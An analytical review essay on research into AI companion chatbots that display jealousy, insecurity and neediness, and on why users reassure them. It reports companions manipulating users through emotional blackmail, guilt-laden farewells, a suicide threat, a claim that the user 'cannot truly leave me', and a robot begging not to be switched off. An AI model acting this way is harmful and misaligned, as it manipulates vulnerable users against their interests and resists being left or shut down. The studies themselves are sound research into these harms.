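Forum screenshots cover far more relationships, including long ones, though users choose what to post. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 people posted on the Reddit forum r/replika between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers read 2,000 of them and identified 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

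GPT-4o labelled 29.3% of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour. Human coders had labelled 22.7% of their sample that way, so GPT-4o may have applied the label more readily.

Zhang and colleagues have no separate category for jealousy. They classify jealousy about a user's human relationships as manipulation, as a form of emotional blackmail, alongside hints that the user should buy the companion a necklace. They classify "obsessive clinginess", such as "I'll do anything to make you stay with me", as control. Manipulation made up 3.5% of the harmful cases (365 excerpts) and 1.0% of everything collected, while control made up 6.2% (639 excerpts) and 1.8%.

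Even if every manipulation case had been about jealousy, it would have been the main problem in about one excerpt in 100. The true share could be higher, because each excerpt counted under only one heading, and a jealous insult might have been classed as verbal abuse. Users might also not post about sulking that has become routine.

Users complained most often that Replika, as a partner, ignored or dismissed their feelings, which is nearly the opposite of neediness. Zhang and colleagues classed 1,358 excerpts as this kind of disregard, compared with 1,004 for control and manipulation together. In one, a parent said that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. Another 314 excerpts concerned infidelity, where the companion claimed a crush on someone else or an affair, giving the user cause to be jealous.

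Most of these conversations predate the current generation of language models, which are much better at staying on topic. Disregard like that in the Monday example has probably become rarer since 2023, but jealousy may not have, because a model that remembers the boyfriend's name can write a more convincing jealous scene.

### Letting language models do the counting

Only software could search millions of conversations for jealousy, but it does not yet detect the subtler kinds well. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models on 2,123 Replika conversations from the same forum. Each model had to assign every conversation to one of eight categories of harm from Zhang and colleagues' scheme, or to "no harm".

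For manipulation, which includes jealousy about other people, the best model reached a precision of 75%, meaning that the human annotator disagreed with a quarter of its manipulation labels. Open control was easier to identify. GPT-4o did best with 91%, though 11 of the 20 models fell below 80%.

This casts some doubt on the 365 cases of manipulation that Zhang and colleagues counted with GPT-4o's help. At 75% precision, about 90 of them would be mistakes, and the model would also have missed some real cases. But they checked 30 excerpts from each category by hand and found substantial agreement, so the error may be smaller in their data.

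Ren and colleagues tested the models against somewhat unreliable labels. One person labelled the conversations, then revised the labels after looking at the models' answers, which probably makes the models look more accurate than they are. The set also consists of conversations that several models had already flagged as unsafe, so the share of each category doesn't measure how common it is in general.

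This sort of count may miss self-doubt altogether. The instructions to the models give an example of a harmless conversation, in which a Replika says that it bullies itself "a lot" and the user tells it to stop. Most people would agree that this is harmless, but the user is also, in a small way, looking after a chatbot that criticises itself.

Other benchmarks cover neediness but don't measure it separately. *INTIMA* (2025) has one code for replies that present the chatbot as better than human company and another for replies that try to keep the user engaged. A jealous message could fall under either, but the second code would also include a cheerful follow-up question. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika with simulated users who had various mental health problems and found that it often encouraged emotional exclusivity,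 with lines such as "You don't need anyone else." Such lines don't express jealousy, so a search for angry or anxious messages would miss them.

*Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) scores companions by attachment theory, which describes how securely people bond with one another. Human judges compared 192 conversations from six models and preferred those with a secure style to dismissing ones, which were distant and reluctant to engage. A developer who used such a test would learn to make companions less cold, but whether they would also learn to make them less clingy depends on how heavily the test penalises anxious companions. The reported contrast is with dismissing ones.

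Whole chat histories, which users can download and donate, are the most promising material for counting how often companion chatbots express jealousy. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 histories from 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika. They found at least one sign that users relied too heavily on their companions in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. The rate of chatbot jealousy could vary just as much depending on whether researchers count histories or messages. A companion that expresses jealousy in one message out of 50 might still do so every week.

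Nguyen and colleagues did not code the chatbots' messages for jealousy, and they excluded 41 transcripts that were purely storytelling, where jealous characters may well be common. Most of the chat histories were also short. Of the 63 people with usable dates, half had histories covering no more than about a tenth of a day. A few histories covered many months, but counting jealousy in long relationships would require many more of that length.

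## Why people respond to a chatbot's displayed needs

People who comfort a chatbot usually know it is software. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, quotes a user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real".

There are three main explanations for why people respond to a chatbot's displayed needs. They may be applying social habits to a machine without thinking, feeling an urge to look after anything that seems to need them, or playing along with a story they know is made up. More than one of these could be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions about who will respond to a chatbot's distress, and when.

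### Social habits applied to machines

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers and television much as they treat one another. They reasoned that for thousands of years only humans showed rich social behaviour, so the brain learned to react to signs of it without needing to check whether they were real. A few cues, such as language, interactivity and a job normally done by a human, are enough to trigger the reaction. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and were polite when giving feedback to a computer.

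If this is why people respond to a chatbot that acts hurt, we would expect them to do so immediately, even with a chatbot they have just met, much as someone might apologise to a shop mannequin after bumping into it. Most replies would be polite, with little feeling behind them. The more humanlike the chatbot, the more people would respond this way, but months of shared history would not matter much.

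### An urge to look after the chatbot

Julian De Freitas, who led the farewell audit, has since proposed a different explanation, based on attachment theory, in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the paper, *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, he finds all four usual markers of attachment among companion users. They stay close to the chatbot, feel distress at losing it, turn to it for comfort and draw enough security from it to get on with their lives. In one study, Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

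Those markers all concern users receiving comfort, but De Freitas adds that companions are also "figures who appear to require it". Because companions seem to have feelings of their own, users can come to feel responsible for them. Manoli and colleagues saw something similar in their interviews, where users felt obliged to protect a companion's memories even though they did not consider the companion "real".

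On this account, a chatbot's signs of need should move people more than ordinary conversation does. The effect should strengthen as users grow more attached, and ignoring the signs should make them feel guilty. Lonely or distressed users might respond most strongly, since *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites research in which people became attached to chatbots when they were in distress and lacked human company. This last prediction extends the theory, because the research was about seeking comfort, not giving it.

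### Willing make-believe

People cry at films without trying to rescue the characters. Users of companion chatbots may be responding in a similar way, except that they also take part in the story. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes a "suspension of disbelief" in which people know that a chatbot is engineered but still engage with it as a humanlike companion.

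Researchers studied how 22 adults perceived the agency of a chatbot called Day, meaning its apparent capacity to act on its own intentions. Over a month, the participants chatted with Day for about 75 hours in total, without knowing that the researchers had given it a goal for each conversation. When Day kept pressing people to say more about their feelings, they saw more intention behind its messages and sometimes felt pushed. When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they thought it was deliberately taking over, and one woman said it had "a mind of its own."

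The researchers then showed participants Day's instructions and the profiles it had built of them. Some felt empowered, while others felt a disenchantment that the researchers compare to seeing puppet strings. This disenchantment does not show that those participants had been pretending. It would follow if people comfort chatbots as part of a game, because learning how the game works spoils it, but it would also follow if the participants had half believed in Day's intentions.

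If users are playing make-believe, they should also be able to stop when they like. Someone could reassure a jealous character, close the app and feel nothing afterwards. Make-believe doesn't as easily explain why a user would still feel guilty at school the next day, though people do sometimes brood over novels.

### Virtual pets and a frightened robot

Toy makers were selling toys that appeared to need care well before chatbots could hold a decent conversation. The Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet popular with children in the 1990s, died if its owner neglected it for long enough. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a report of the distress this caused, and mentions the mourning ceremonies that people in Japan held for Sony's AIBO robot dogs after repair services ended. A Tamagotchi couldn't converse and had no human role, so it lacked most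 of the cues that are supposed to trigger social habits, but its apparent need seems to have been enough to trigger them. These are anecdotes, however, and children also grieve for teddy bears, which don't appear to need anything.

In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, 85 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with the others. A voice over the loudspeakers then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 of them, Nao responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

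Thirteen of the 43 people whose robot objected to being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. People who switched it off waited 10 seconds on average if it had objected and less than 5 if it had not. Of the 14 who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. A few gave more practical reasons, such as being afraid of doing something wrong.

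Horstmann and colleagues interpret this as support for Reeves and Nass. But they had also predicted that people would be more reluctant to switch off the chatty robot than the businesslike one, and the robot's manner made no significant difference to that decision. Its plea did make a significant difference, which fits the caregiving account better. But the plea combined fear with a request, and the experiment had no robot that calmly asked to stay on, so some people may have left it on only because it asked.

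Thirty of the 43 switched the frightened robot off anyway. Some may have felt sorry for it but taken the announcement as an instruction. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, based on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which every participant showed compassion for a robot but still followed orders to give it the strongest electric shock. Counting the people who obey a robot's plea can therefore miss others who were moved by it.

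### Comforting a chatbot that makes mistakes

The students had a physical robot in front of them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, tested whether text could have a similar effect. They told 244 people plainly that they would be working with an AI, then had each of them label 20 pictures with it. The chatbot got the first 12 right and the last eight wrong, then apologised and blamed its long hours and a hot, dusty workplace.

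The researchers independently varied the chatbot's name (Jamie or AI-Bot-002), whether it expressed sadness and self-blame or just stated the facts, and whether it used emojis. Raters scored the participants' messages for emotional support on a scale from 1 to 9.

When the chatbot expressed emotion, the typical score for comfort in participants' messages rose from about 2.2 to 3.0, a real but small increase (converted from the paper's logarithms back to the original scale). Messages scoring 1 to 3 ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings, so the typical participant gave even the sad chatbot very little comfort. Only the version with a human name, sad language and emojis averaged about 4.4, roughly the level of "That's okay, don't worry."

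Empathy statistically accounted for the effect of sad language on comforting, as would be expected if comforting is a caregiving response. Emojis increased comforting by about as much but did not significantly increase empathy, which suggests habit instead. The experiment therefore offers some support for both accounts. The empathy result is somewhat uncertain, though, because Li and colleagues asked about empathy after the chat, and people who had just comforted Jamie might have concluded that they had felt sorry for it.

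Some participants comforted the chatbot even though they knew it was an AI. One tried to cheer it up while writing, "I know it can't really feel emotions", and another thought it would be "cruel not to comfort it". Those who refused mostly said that a program has no real feelings. None of the participants had any history with the chatbot, and it never suggested that they might abandon it.

### Five ways to object to a goodbye

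De Freitas and colleagues followed their audit with three experiments on what happens when a chatbot objects to someone leaving. In Study 2, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They then sent a goodbye and received one of six randomly chosen replies. Five came from the audit, and the sixth was a friendly goodbye used as the control. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for extra time but did not mention it beforehand.

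| Jessie's reply | Average further messages | Compared with control | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care" (control) | 0.23 | — | 16 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 15.7 times | 98 |
| "No, you're not going" (grabs the user's arm) | 1.59 | 6.9 times | 63 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 6.3 times | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 4.3 times | 43 |
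| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 4.0 times | 42 |

All five replies kept people in the chat longer than the control did. The paper's best-known figure, that such farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times, comes from the reply "I want to say one more thing", which expresses no need. The figure is the increase over the control, so people who got this reply sent nearly 16 times as many messages as the control group.

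The plea "I exist solely for you", which continued "Please don't leave, I need you!", had the smallest effect of the five on messages, words and time, although it was only slightly behind "You're leaving already?" The plea quadrupled the number of messages, but the starting number was so low that people still sent less than one more on average.

The control reply, "Goodbye and take care", may also exaggerate all these effects because it closes the conversation, while most of the other replies leave something to answer. A better comparison would have been a friendly reply that also invited an answer, such as "Have a good evening! What are you having for dinner?" Without one, readers can't tell how much of the effect came from emotional pressure and how much from an unfinished exchange.

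### Curiosity, anger and good manners

To find out why people stayed, De Freitas and colleagues asked them how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when the reply arrived. They then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a farewell increased a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly then did more in the chat. Both results together would suggest that the farewell worked partly through that feeling.

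Curiosity helped explain the extra messages, words and time after "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five farewells, but not the extra time, probably because people sent a short retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. After "I exist solely for you", curiosity worked in the opposite direction, and the researchers suggest that the message's neediness may have put people off.

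These results are weaker evidence than the effects in the table. The researchers assigned the farewells at random but could not assign participants' feelings, which participants reported only after the chat. Spending five minutes questioning Jessie might well have led someone to remember being curious.

The analysis also left out politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each of five types of manipulative farewell, in which people had replied to the farewell at least once. Of those who replied to "I exist solely for you", 54% were polite, 21% pushed back and only 2% seemed curious. When Jessie asked whether it mattered to them at all, one person replied, "You have been more than enough." Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Across all five types, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were going.

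This is good evidence for the habit account. People had known Jessie for 15 minutes, and many excused themselves as they would from a clingy stranger at a party. But the sample excluded the many people who left without replying.

### Longer conversations and the cost of neediness

In Study 3, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a longer conversation makes a chatbot harder to leave, as it should if people respond because they have grown attached to it. The 1,160 participants chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes and then received either a neutral goodbye or a teasing reply, "I want to say one more thing". The teasing reply again kept people much longer, and it worked just as well after 5 minutes as after 15. Curiosity again helped explain the extra time and messages. The researchers report that it also helped explain the extra words, but their margin of error for that result includes zero.

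This is weak evidence about attachment. Ten extra minutes is little compared with months of nightly conversations. The researchers also tested only the farewell that relies on curiosity and did not ask about guilt. Pleading might become more effective as people get to know a companion, even though teasing does not.

In Study 4, which examined the risks to the company, another 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional companion app. A user says goodbye, and the chatbot gives one of the same five replies or a plain "Okay. That's all for now." The participants then rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, and whether the company should be liable.

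Compared with a plain goodbye, the needy reply "I exist solely for you" raised the intention to leave from 46 to 70, the intention to criticise from 35 to 62, and perceived liability from 58 to 76. Only the reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm did worse. The teaser "One more thing" did not differ significantly from the plain goodbye on any of these ratings. Based on these results alone, a company would have far more reason to tease its users than to plead with them.

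Real customers may react differently, because the people in Study 4 judged a stranger's chatbot from one line. Someone who has spent a year with a companion might read that line as proof of love. Still, some people who had talked to Jessie in Study 2 disliked its neediness enough to complain on Reddit, where one called it "possessive and clingy".

### Why long-term users report guilt

Guilt explained nothing in Study 2, but people with established companions repeatedly describe feeling it. In a Reddit post that Knox and colleagues reproduce, a Replika user worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it. The user felt negligent for creating something that depended on them, and had not spoken to it for about a day because they could hardly look it in the eyes. Other users on the same forum described "guilt and shame" at deleting a companion or leaving it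 idle.

The simplest explanation is that guilt takes time to develop. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to matter little in their experiment, because people mostly feel guilty towards those they are already close to. The best evidence on how feelings change over time comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made some versions of the chatbot act warm and eager for a relationship, and others cold and formal, by adjusting the model's internal activity.

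Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points out of 100 each week, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. After the month, 44% of participants chose to spend time saying goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once. These results fit a growing bond, but most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the longer or shorter study. Participants were also fairly likely to say goodbye to the coldest version, which may have been courtesy.

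Users may also become less certain over time that a chatbot isn't conscious. After a month, people who had used the warmer versions believed more strongly than the others that AI is really conscious, by about five points out of 100. A single conversation had no significant effect. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, but a user who is even slightly unsure might feel guilty about ignoring a plea that a confident sceptic would dismiss.

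The experiment may also have given people an excuse to leave. Participants in Study 2 did not choose to leave Jessie, because a message told them that their required time was over and that they would now send a farewell. Leaving is easier when a researcher has told you to say goodbye than when you decide to close the app to go on a date. Study 2 also asked only about the goodbye, while long-term users tend to feel guilty about bigger things, such as dating someone or deleting an account.

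Guilt could also be common among long-term users because guilt-prone people are more likely to stay, even if no one's guilt grows with use. Someone who feels nothing when a companion chatbot pleads may get bored or irritated and delete the app within a week, while someone who feels guilty may keep using it long enough to be interviewed.

The two findings may not conflict. The mediation test measured whether guilt explained why people kept chatting, and the result could be negative even if some of them felt guilty. Guilt can also make people stay away, as it did for the Replika user who avoided the companion for a day, and a study that measured only extra messages would miss that effect.

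None of these studies can separate the explanations, because none measured guilt in the same people from their first conversation onwards. A trial like Kirk and colleagues' could give some new users a companion that pleads when they leave and others one that only says goodnight. Participants would choose when to leave, and researchers would ask them about guilt every week, including those who quit. If habit is the main cause, people should be about as polite in the fourth week as on the first evening. If people are responding as caregivers, guilt should grow with attachment, mostly among those whose companion pleads. To test for make-believe, the researchers could show half of the users the instructions that produce the pleading and see who still responds to it.

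## How users reassure a jealous or insecure chatbot

Most of what researchers know about how people respond to a companion that seems jealous or insecure comes from two interview studies. Pang and colleagues interviewed people in romantic relationships with chatbots, mostly young women who posted about these relationships on a Chinese platform. Chen and Hiniker interviewed young adults from seven countries and collected excerpts from their chats.

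### The two studies

Pang and colleagues contacted more than 200 people who had posted about chatbot romance on rednote, and interviewed 30. Each was in a relationship with a chatbot and had written at least ten posts or comments about it. The relationships had lasted between one month and nearly five years, and ten participants also had a human partner. The interviews lasted from 40 minutes to three hours. To help the researchers prepare questions, participants first sent in a screenshot, post or story about a memorable moment.

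The lead researchers belong to the same community, and two of them had tried intimate relationships with chatbots. They think this made participants more frank, but accept that it may have made their own interpretations more favourable.

They argue that a companion first relieves its user of the effort of human relationships and then creates new effort by simulating jealousy, anger and insecurity. Their quotations support the first half better than the second, because they include several jealous or insecure lines from companions but hardly ever the user's reply.

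Chen and Hiniker interviewed each of their 16 participants for about an hour, then gave each one an online board with 13 prompts, such as a bedtime conversation or a task done together, and asked for screenshots of matching chats. Thirteen people supplied some. Participants chose what to share, but screenshots preserve a chatbot's exact words, which someone recalling them a year later might exaggerate. Six of the 16 had ended their relationships, whereas Pang and colleagues accepted only people whose relationships were continuing, so they would have missed anyone who had left a jealous companion for good.

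### A morning on Maoxiang

The woman on Maoxiang, who had been with her companion for one to two years, gave the fullest account of a single exchange. When she declared her love, the companion displayed insecurity by asking whether she meant it. She had not mentioned a rival or said she was about to leave.

Her response depended on how she read the question. "It felt like deep down he was really insecure," she said. But she also suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform "trying to nudge me into chatting". A user who saw only a nudge could ignore it, but an insecure partner seems to need an answer.

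She also engaged in *role-taking*, which means adopting the chatbot's supposed point of view and weighing its supposed needs. She reasoned that the companion's sense of time came almost entirely from their conversations, so it might fear being ignored and might need company more than she did. She was mistaken about the technology, since the model runs only when the app requests a message and isn't waiting in between. But anyone who pictured the companion this way would find it hard to leave the question unanswered.

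The user reassured the chatbot, and her answer triggered the next round. She kept swearing that she loved him, but said "he just wouldn't believe me".

Something similar happened in a role-play where she was a student and the companion was her professor. She was trying to follow the lecture, but the companion became fixated on a male student in the next seat and accused her of being unfaithful. This time she found the behaviour "completely unreasonable" rather than sad, but she still had to explain herself repeatedly to a companion she otherwise relied on to take her side.

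### Why reassurance may not work

Reassurance can change what a person believes, at least for a while, but for a chatbot it is only one line among many in the text that the model continues. If the persona includes "He can't believe that anyone would love him," the app sends that line to the model again with every message. When the user swears that she loves him, a reply that simply took her word for it would therefore be out of character. In a long conversation, the app may also drop the oldest messages to save space but keep the persona, so her assurance eventually disappears from the text.

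A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this could lengthen a morning. If the chatbot has a 70% chance of expressing doubt again after each assurance, however many she has given, she will need to give 3.3 on average, and on about one morning in six, five will not be enough. A person whose chance of asking again also started at 70%, but halved with each further answer because the earlier ones had helped, would need only two on average and almost never more than four.

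Companion chatbots' habit of asking questions could produce the same loop. Chen and Hiniker found that companions ended nearly every exchange with a question. One woman said of her Replika that whenever she spoke, it "had something else to ask me". If a chatbot is playing an insecure character, it may well respond to a user's reassurance by asking whether she really means it.

Chen and Hiniker do not report what the Maoxiang companion's persona contained, so we don't know which explanation fits it. Pang and colleagues' study includes a clearer case of a persona outweighing what the user wanted. The woman who had written in a prompt that her companion did not like her could not get it to accept her as a girlfriend just by asking.

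A chatbot's own promises are also unreliable. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants described an imaginary dinner, her companion made unwanted sexual remarks. It apologised when she told it to stop, then started again. The apology became part of the conversation but did not change the description of the character.

Changing the text that the model keeps receiving should work better than making another promise. The user could add a line to the persona saying that the chatbot has learned to trust her, or get the app to save this as a memory. Neither team tested whether either change stops the questions.

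### Guilt, promises and apologies

Not every user answers a needy message by declaring love. One of Pang and colleagues' participants, whose companion said it hoped not to be forgotten during evenings with close female friends, mainly felt guilty, "like I'm betraying her". Pang and colleagues call this participant "her" in the text but list the pronouns as he/him in a table. If the participant is a man, the female friends are possible rivals, and the message sounds more like jealousy. The researchers do not say whether the participant stayed at home or said anything comforting, so guilt may have been the whole response.

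*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes a user who valued the chatbot as someone who would "never ask for anything in return". A chatbot that starts asking for reassurance loses part of its appeal to such a user.

A companion can create a feeling of duty without objecting to anything. When one man in Pang and colleagues' study imagined marrying a woman one day, his companion told him, "I will always be here waiting for you." He found this deeply moving, and also said that he could not abandon the companion because "that would be irresponsible of me".

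Some companions' messages seem to call for a promise. The one that asked how long its user would stay interested also accused her of giving someone hope and then abandoning them. Pang and colleagues write that she needed to soothe this simulated anxiety, but they do not quote her answer. An honest promise would have been difficult because, although she could say that she would not look for a more advanced AI, OpenAI decides when to replace the ChatGPT model her companion ran on.

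The student whose companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it responded, "What do you mean? What makes you concerned about that?" Chen and Hiniker present this as a user being drawn into comforting a chatbot, although he may just have been surprised. Either way, asking what is wrong invites the model to describe the fear at greater length. The same companion did not object when he left for school, but told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that night.

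A woman using Character.AI often ended up apologising to her companion. She told Pang and colleagues that its demands for commitments made her feel she was losing her sense of agency. She also said she readily reflects on her behaviour and admits mistakes, so her apologies may have come as much from her own habits as from the companion's demands.

### Playing down the rival

Another Character.AI user, whose companion had asked why she had another man, tried to remove the reason for its jealousy by calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend". The companion then responded a little more positively. People sometimes do the same with a jealous partner. It may help with a chatbot because the stories in its training data contain fewer jealous scenes about best friends than about boyfriends.

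The improvement did not last. When she visited her boyfriend's city, the companion sent notifications asking where she was, why she was with someone else and "What does he do for you?" Chen and Hiniker do not explain what prompted them. The word "boyfriend" may still have been in the saved conversation, or the persona may have led the model to treat any man as a rival. She called the messages a "very masculine, protective response" and did not much like them. She gave an interview but shared no screenshots, so the quoted wording comes from her memory.

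Unlike swearing love, her tactic for calming the companion required her to describe her own life inaccurately and remember to keep doing so.

### When making up costs money

When a 23-year-old woman who used the app BIMOBIMO quarrelled with her AI companion, it would angrily block her, and she had to make an effort to win it back. The app allowed a set number of free messages a day. Arguing used them up "really fast", she said, "and then you have to pay for more."

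Chen and Hiniker do not say what the arguments were about, so jealousy may not have been involved. They also do not say whether the app actually blocked her or the character only said it had. But her account links a companion's displayed anger to a payment more directly than any other in the two studies.

A daily message limit brings in money from any talkative user, including a happy one, so it does not show that anyone designed the arguments to sell messages. To find out whether arguments increased spending, researchers would need to compare what users paid on days with and without them. They would also need to count the users who got tired of arguing and deleted the app, since those users stop paying.

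### Leaving

Some people leave rather than reassure the companion. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself had chosen the character without knowing the book it came from, and at first it seemed like a gentleman. Later it objected to her clothes and told her that she looked like an idiot and was overreacting.

She ended the relationship despite the threat. The threat frightened her even though, as she put it, the companion was "not a real person", because suicide was "not a light topic". She was afraid to try another relationship with a chatbot. Chen and Hiniker do not report what she replied or how long she took to leave, so she may have tried to calm the companion first.

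Another participant had more doubts about leaving after a gentler goodbye. She had used Replika for support while studying for an exam and decided to delete it afterwards. Their farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. That relationship ended too. When she logged in again several years later to look up old chats for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

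### Changing the character, or refusing to

Users can often edit or regenerate a jealous message instead of answering it. The participant in Pang and colleagues' study who compared herself to a director would "directly modify or refresh his responses" if the companion failed to follow her storyline. She did not mention using this on jealousy, but it should work better than reassurance because it removes the accusation from the text that the model continues. Answering would leave both the accusation and the reply in that text, and the scene would still be about jealousy.

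Other users change the character over time. The woman who had modelled her companion on a jealous and controlling ex-boyfriend reshaped it into what she called a "guiding partner", and credited it with making her calmer at work. Pang and colleagues do not say how much she changed the companion by editing its persona and how much by the way she talked to it.

Many of the most attached users come to dislike having this control. The woman whose companion feared being replaced by a better AI had started with very strict prompts, but she grew uncomfortable with them and eventually discarded them because "even giving him a prompt felt like bullying him". Five other participants in the same study emptied their prompts, wanting to treat the companion as an independent individual. One of the six said that she "did not want him to suffer anymore". In Manoli and colleagues' study, the users who felt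 obliged to protect their companions were also aware that they had power over them.

If months of chat have already established an anxious character, a companion can stay anxious after the user empties its persona prompt. Emptying the prompt therefore does not make the companion independent, and it takes away the user's easiest way to change that character.

At another point, the same companion told its user that she only thought she was in control. It wrote that it was really the one in control, "because you cannot truly leave me". This was false of the software, since she could close the app at any time, but it may have described her feelings fairly accurately.

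Another woman who had emptied her prompts wanted an equal relationship but doubted that a chatbot could sustain one. She said she still kept strict control because limited memory and unstable replies meant her companion could not take over. She was also the one asking for commitment, and lectured the companion about responsibility, telling it not to make empty promises and to understand what she sacrificed for it. It replied that there could "never be a bad ending between us", but keeping that promise depends partly on the companies whose models she used.

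### The magic circle

A user could also answer a jealous message by pointing out that a chatbot has no claim on anyone. Pang and colleagues suggest why attached users tend not to do this. They borrow the historian Johan Huizinga's idea of a *magic circle*, which scholars of games use to describe the protected space in which the rules of play apply. A chess player does not object that the king is a piece of wood. Similarly, people who date a chatbot know that it is a language model but choose to treat the relationship as real.

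Staying immersed takes deliberate effort. One participant opened the app only late at night, alone in her bedroom with the lights off, so that the outside world could not interfere. Another said "you have to play along to feel the magic" and that constantly analysing the algorithm would ruin the romance. In this setting, the fitting answer to "Do you really love me?" is "Yes, I swear", because explaining how language models work would deal with the jealousy but also spoil the romance.

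Users who step out of the role-play may still get jealous messages, because the model uses whatever they type to write the character's next reply. When Carlos reminded Grok's Ani that it was an AI companion, the model responded as if he had insulted the character and continued the quarrel.

The idea fits the bedroom with the lights off better than it fits the woman visiting her boyfriend. She was not in the mood to play when the notifications arrived, and they were about a real person she was with. Jealousy is hard to keep inside a game because it is usually about the player's life outside it. A user can play along with a story about an imaginary dragon for an hour, but a companion that objects to her friends can affect how she spends her time away from the app.

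### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Chen and Hiniker treat the same exchanges as a product design problem. A *deceptive pattern* is an interface that gets people to act against their own interests, such as one that makes a subscription easy to start and difficult to cancel. Chen and Hiniker define *relationship-based deceptive patterns* as ones that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own.

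They give two examples that predate today's chatbots. One is confirmshaming, in which the wording of the button for declining an offer implies that the user is doing something disappointing. The other is an app character that urges the user to do something. A companion chatbot can apply this kind of pressure in a conversation about the user's own life and adjust it to each reply.

Under the definition, a company must benefit from what the user does and the user must be worse off for doing it, and each part needs its own evidence. The woman who paid for messages after arguing comes closest to meeting both, although she was still in the relationship and may have thought it worth the money. It is less clear that Maoxiang's owner gained anything from the user who spent her mornings swearing that she loved her companion, because she might have chatted just as long with one that seemed content.

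Another user created the Character.AI character that threatened suicide. The company supplied the model and allowed the threat to reach a young woman who wanted to leave, so it has some responsibility, but that is different from writing the threat itself. Chen and Hiniker describe companions as designed to hold on to their users, yet their evidence is users' accounts and screenshots, with no instructions or internal documents from the companies.

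Pang and colleagues attribute much more of the behaviour to users. They write that even a companion's resistance "operates within a relational ecosystem that the user has configured or permitted". This fits the woman who built a jealous ex-boyfriend quite well, but it fits the student less well, since he had only complained about studying and asked his companion how it was. "Permitted" is also used broadly here, because people cannot knowingly permit instructions or training they have never seen.

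If users' own settings and habits produce most displays of need, the same app should behave very differently with different people, and editing the persona should usually reduce them. If the company's design produces them, similar pleas should appear across many users and continue after the persona is edited. One study had 30 participants across more than a dozen platforms and the other had 16 across about as many, so there are too few people on any one app to compare.

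### How many users comfort a companion

In a third interview study, *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) spoke to 52 people in China aged 18 to 35 who used chatbots for emotional support or saw them as friends or partners. Four of them (8%) talked about comforting the AI. One said that if the companion got angry, "I'd think about how to comfort him."

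Pang and colleagues also counted how many of their participants brought up related experiences, and their figures are much higher.

| Study | What the researchers counted | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Effort to keep the companion or the relationship stable, including reassurance | 16 of 30 |
| Pang and colleagues | Jealousy, on either side, that affected the relationship | 7 of 30 |
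| Pang and colleagues | Guilt or duty about abandoning, changing or replacing the companion | 6 of 30 |
| Chen and colleagues | Wanting to comfort the companion's negative emotions | 3 of 52 |
| Chen and colleagues | Comforting a companion that seemed distressed | 1 of 52 |
| Chen and colleagues | Guilt about neglecting the companion | 2 of 52 |

The figure of four therefore combines three people who wanted to comfort a companion with one who described doing it. All four raised the subject themselves. The interviews lasted only 25 to 35 minutes, and none of the 18 questions in the guide asked about the AI's moods or whether the user ever soothed it. The count is good evidence that some people comfort chatbots without an interviewer suggesting it, but it doesn't show what share do so, even among these 52, because someone who reassured a companion every night might never have thought to mention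 it.

The count is only four, so a disagreement over how to code a single passage could also change it to three or five. When two of the researchers recoded six transcripts as a check, their consistency averaged about 77%.

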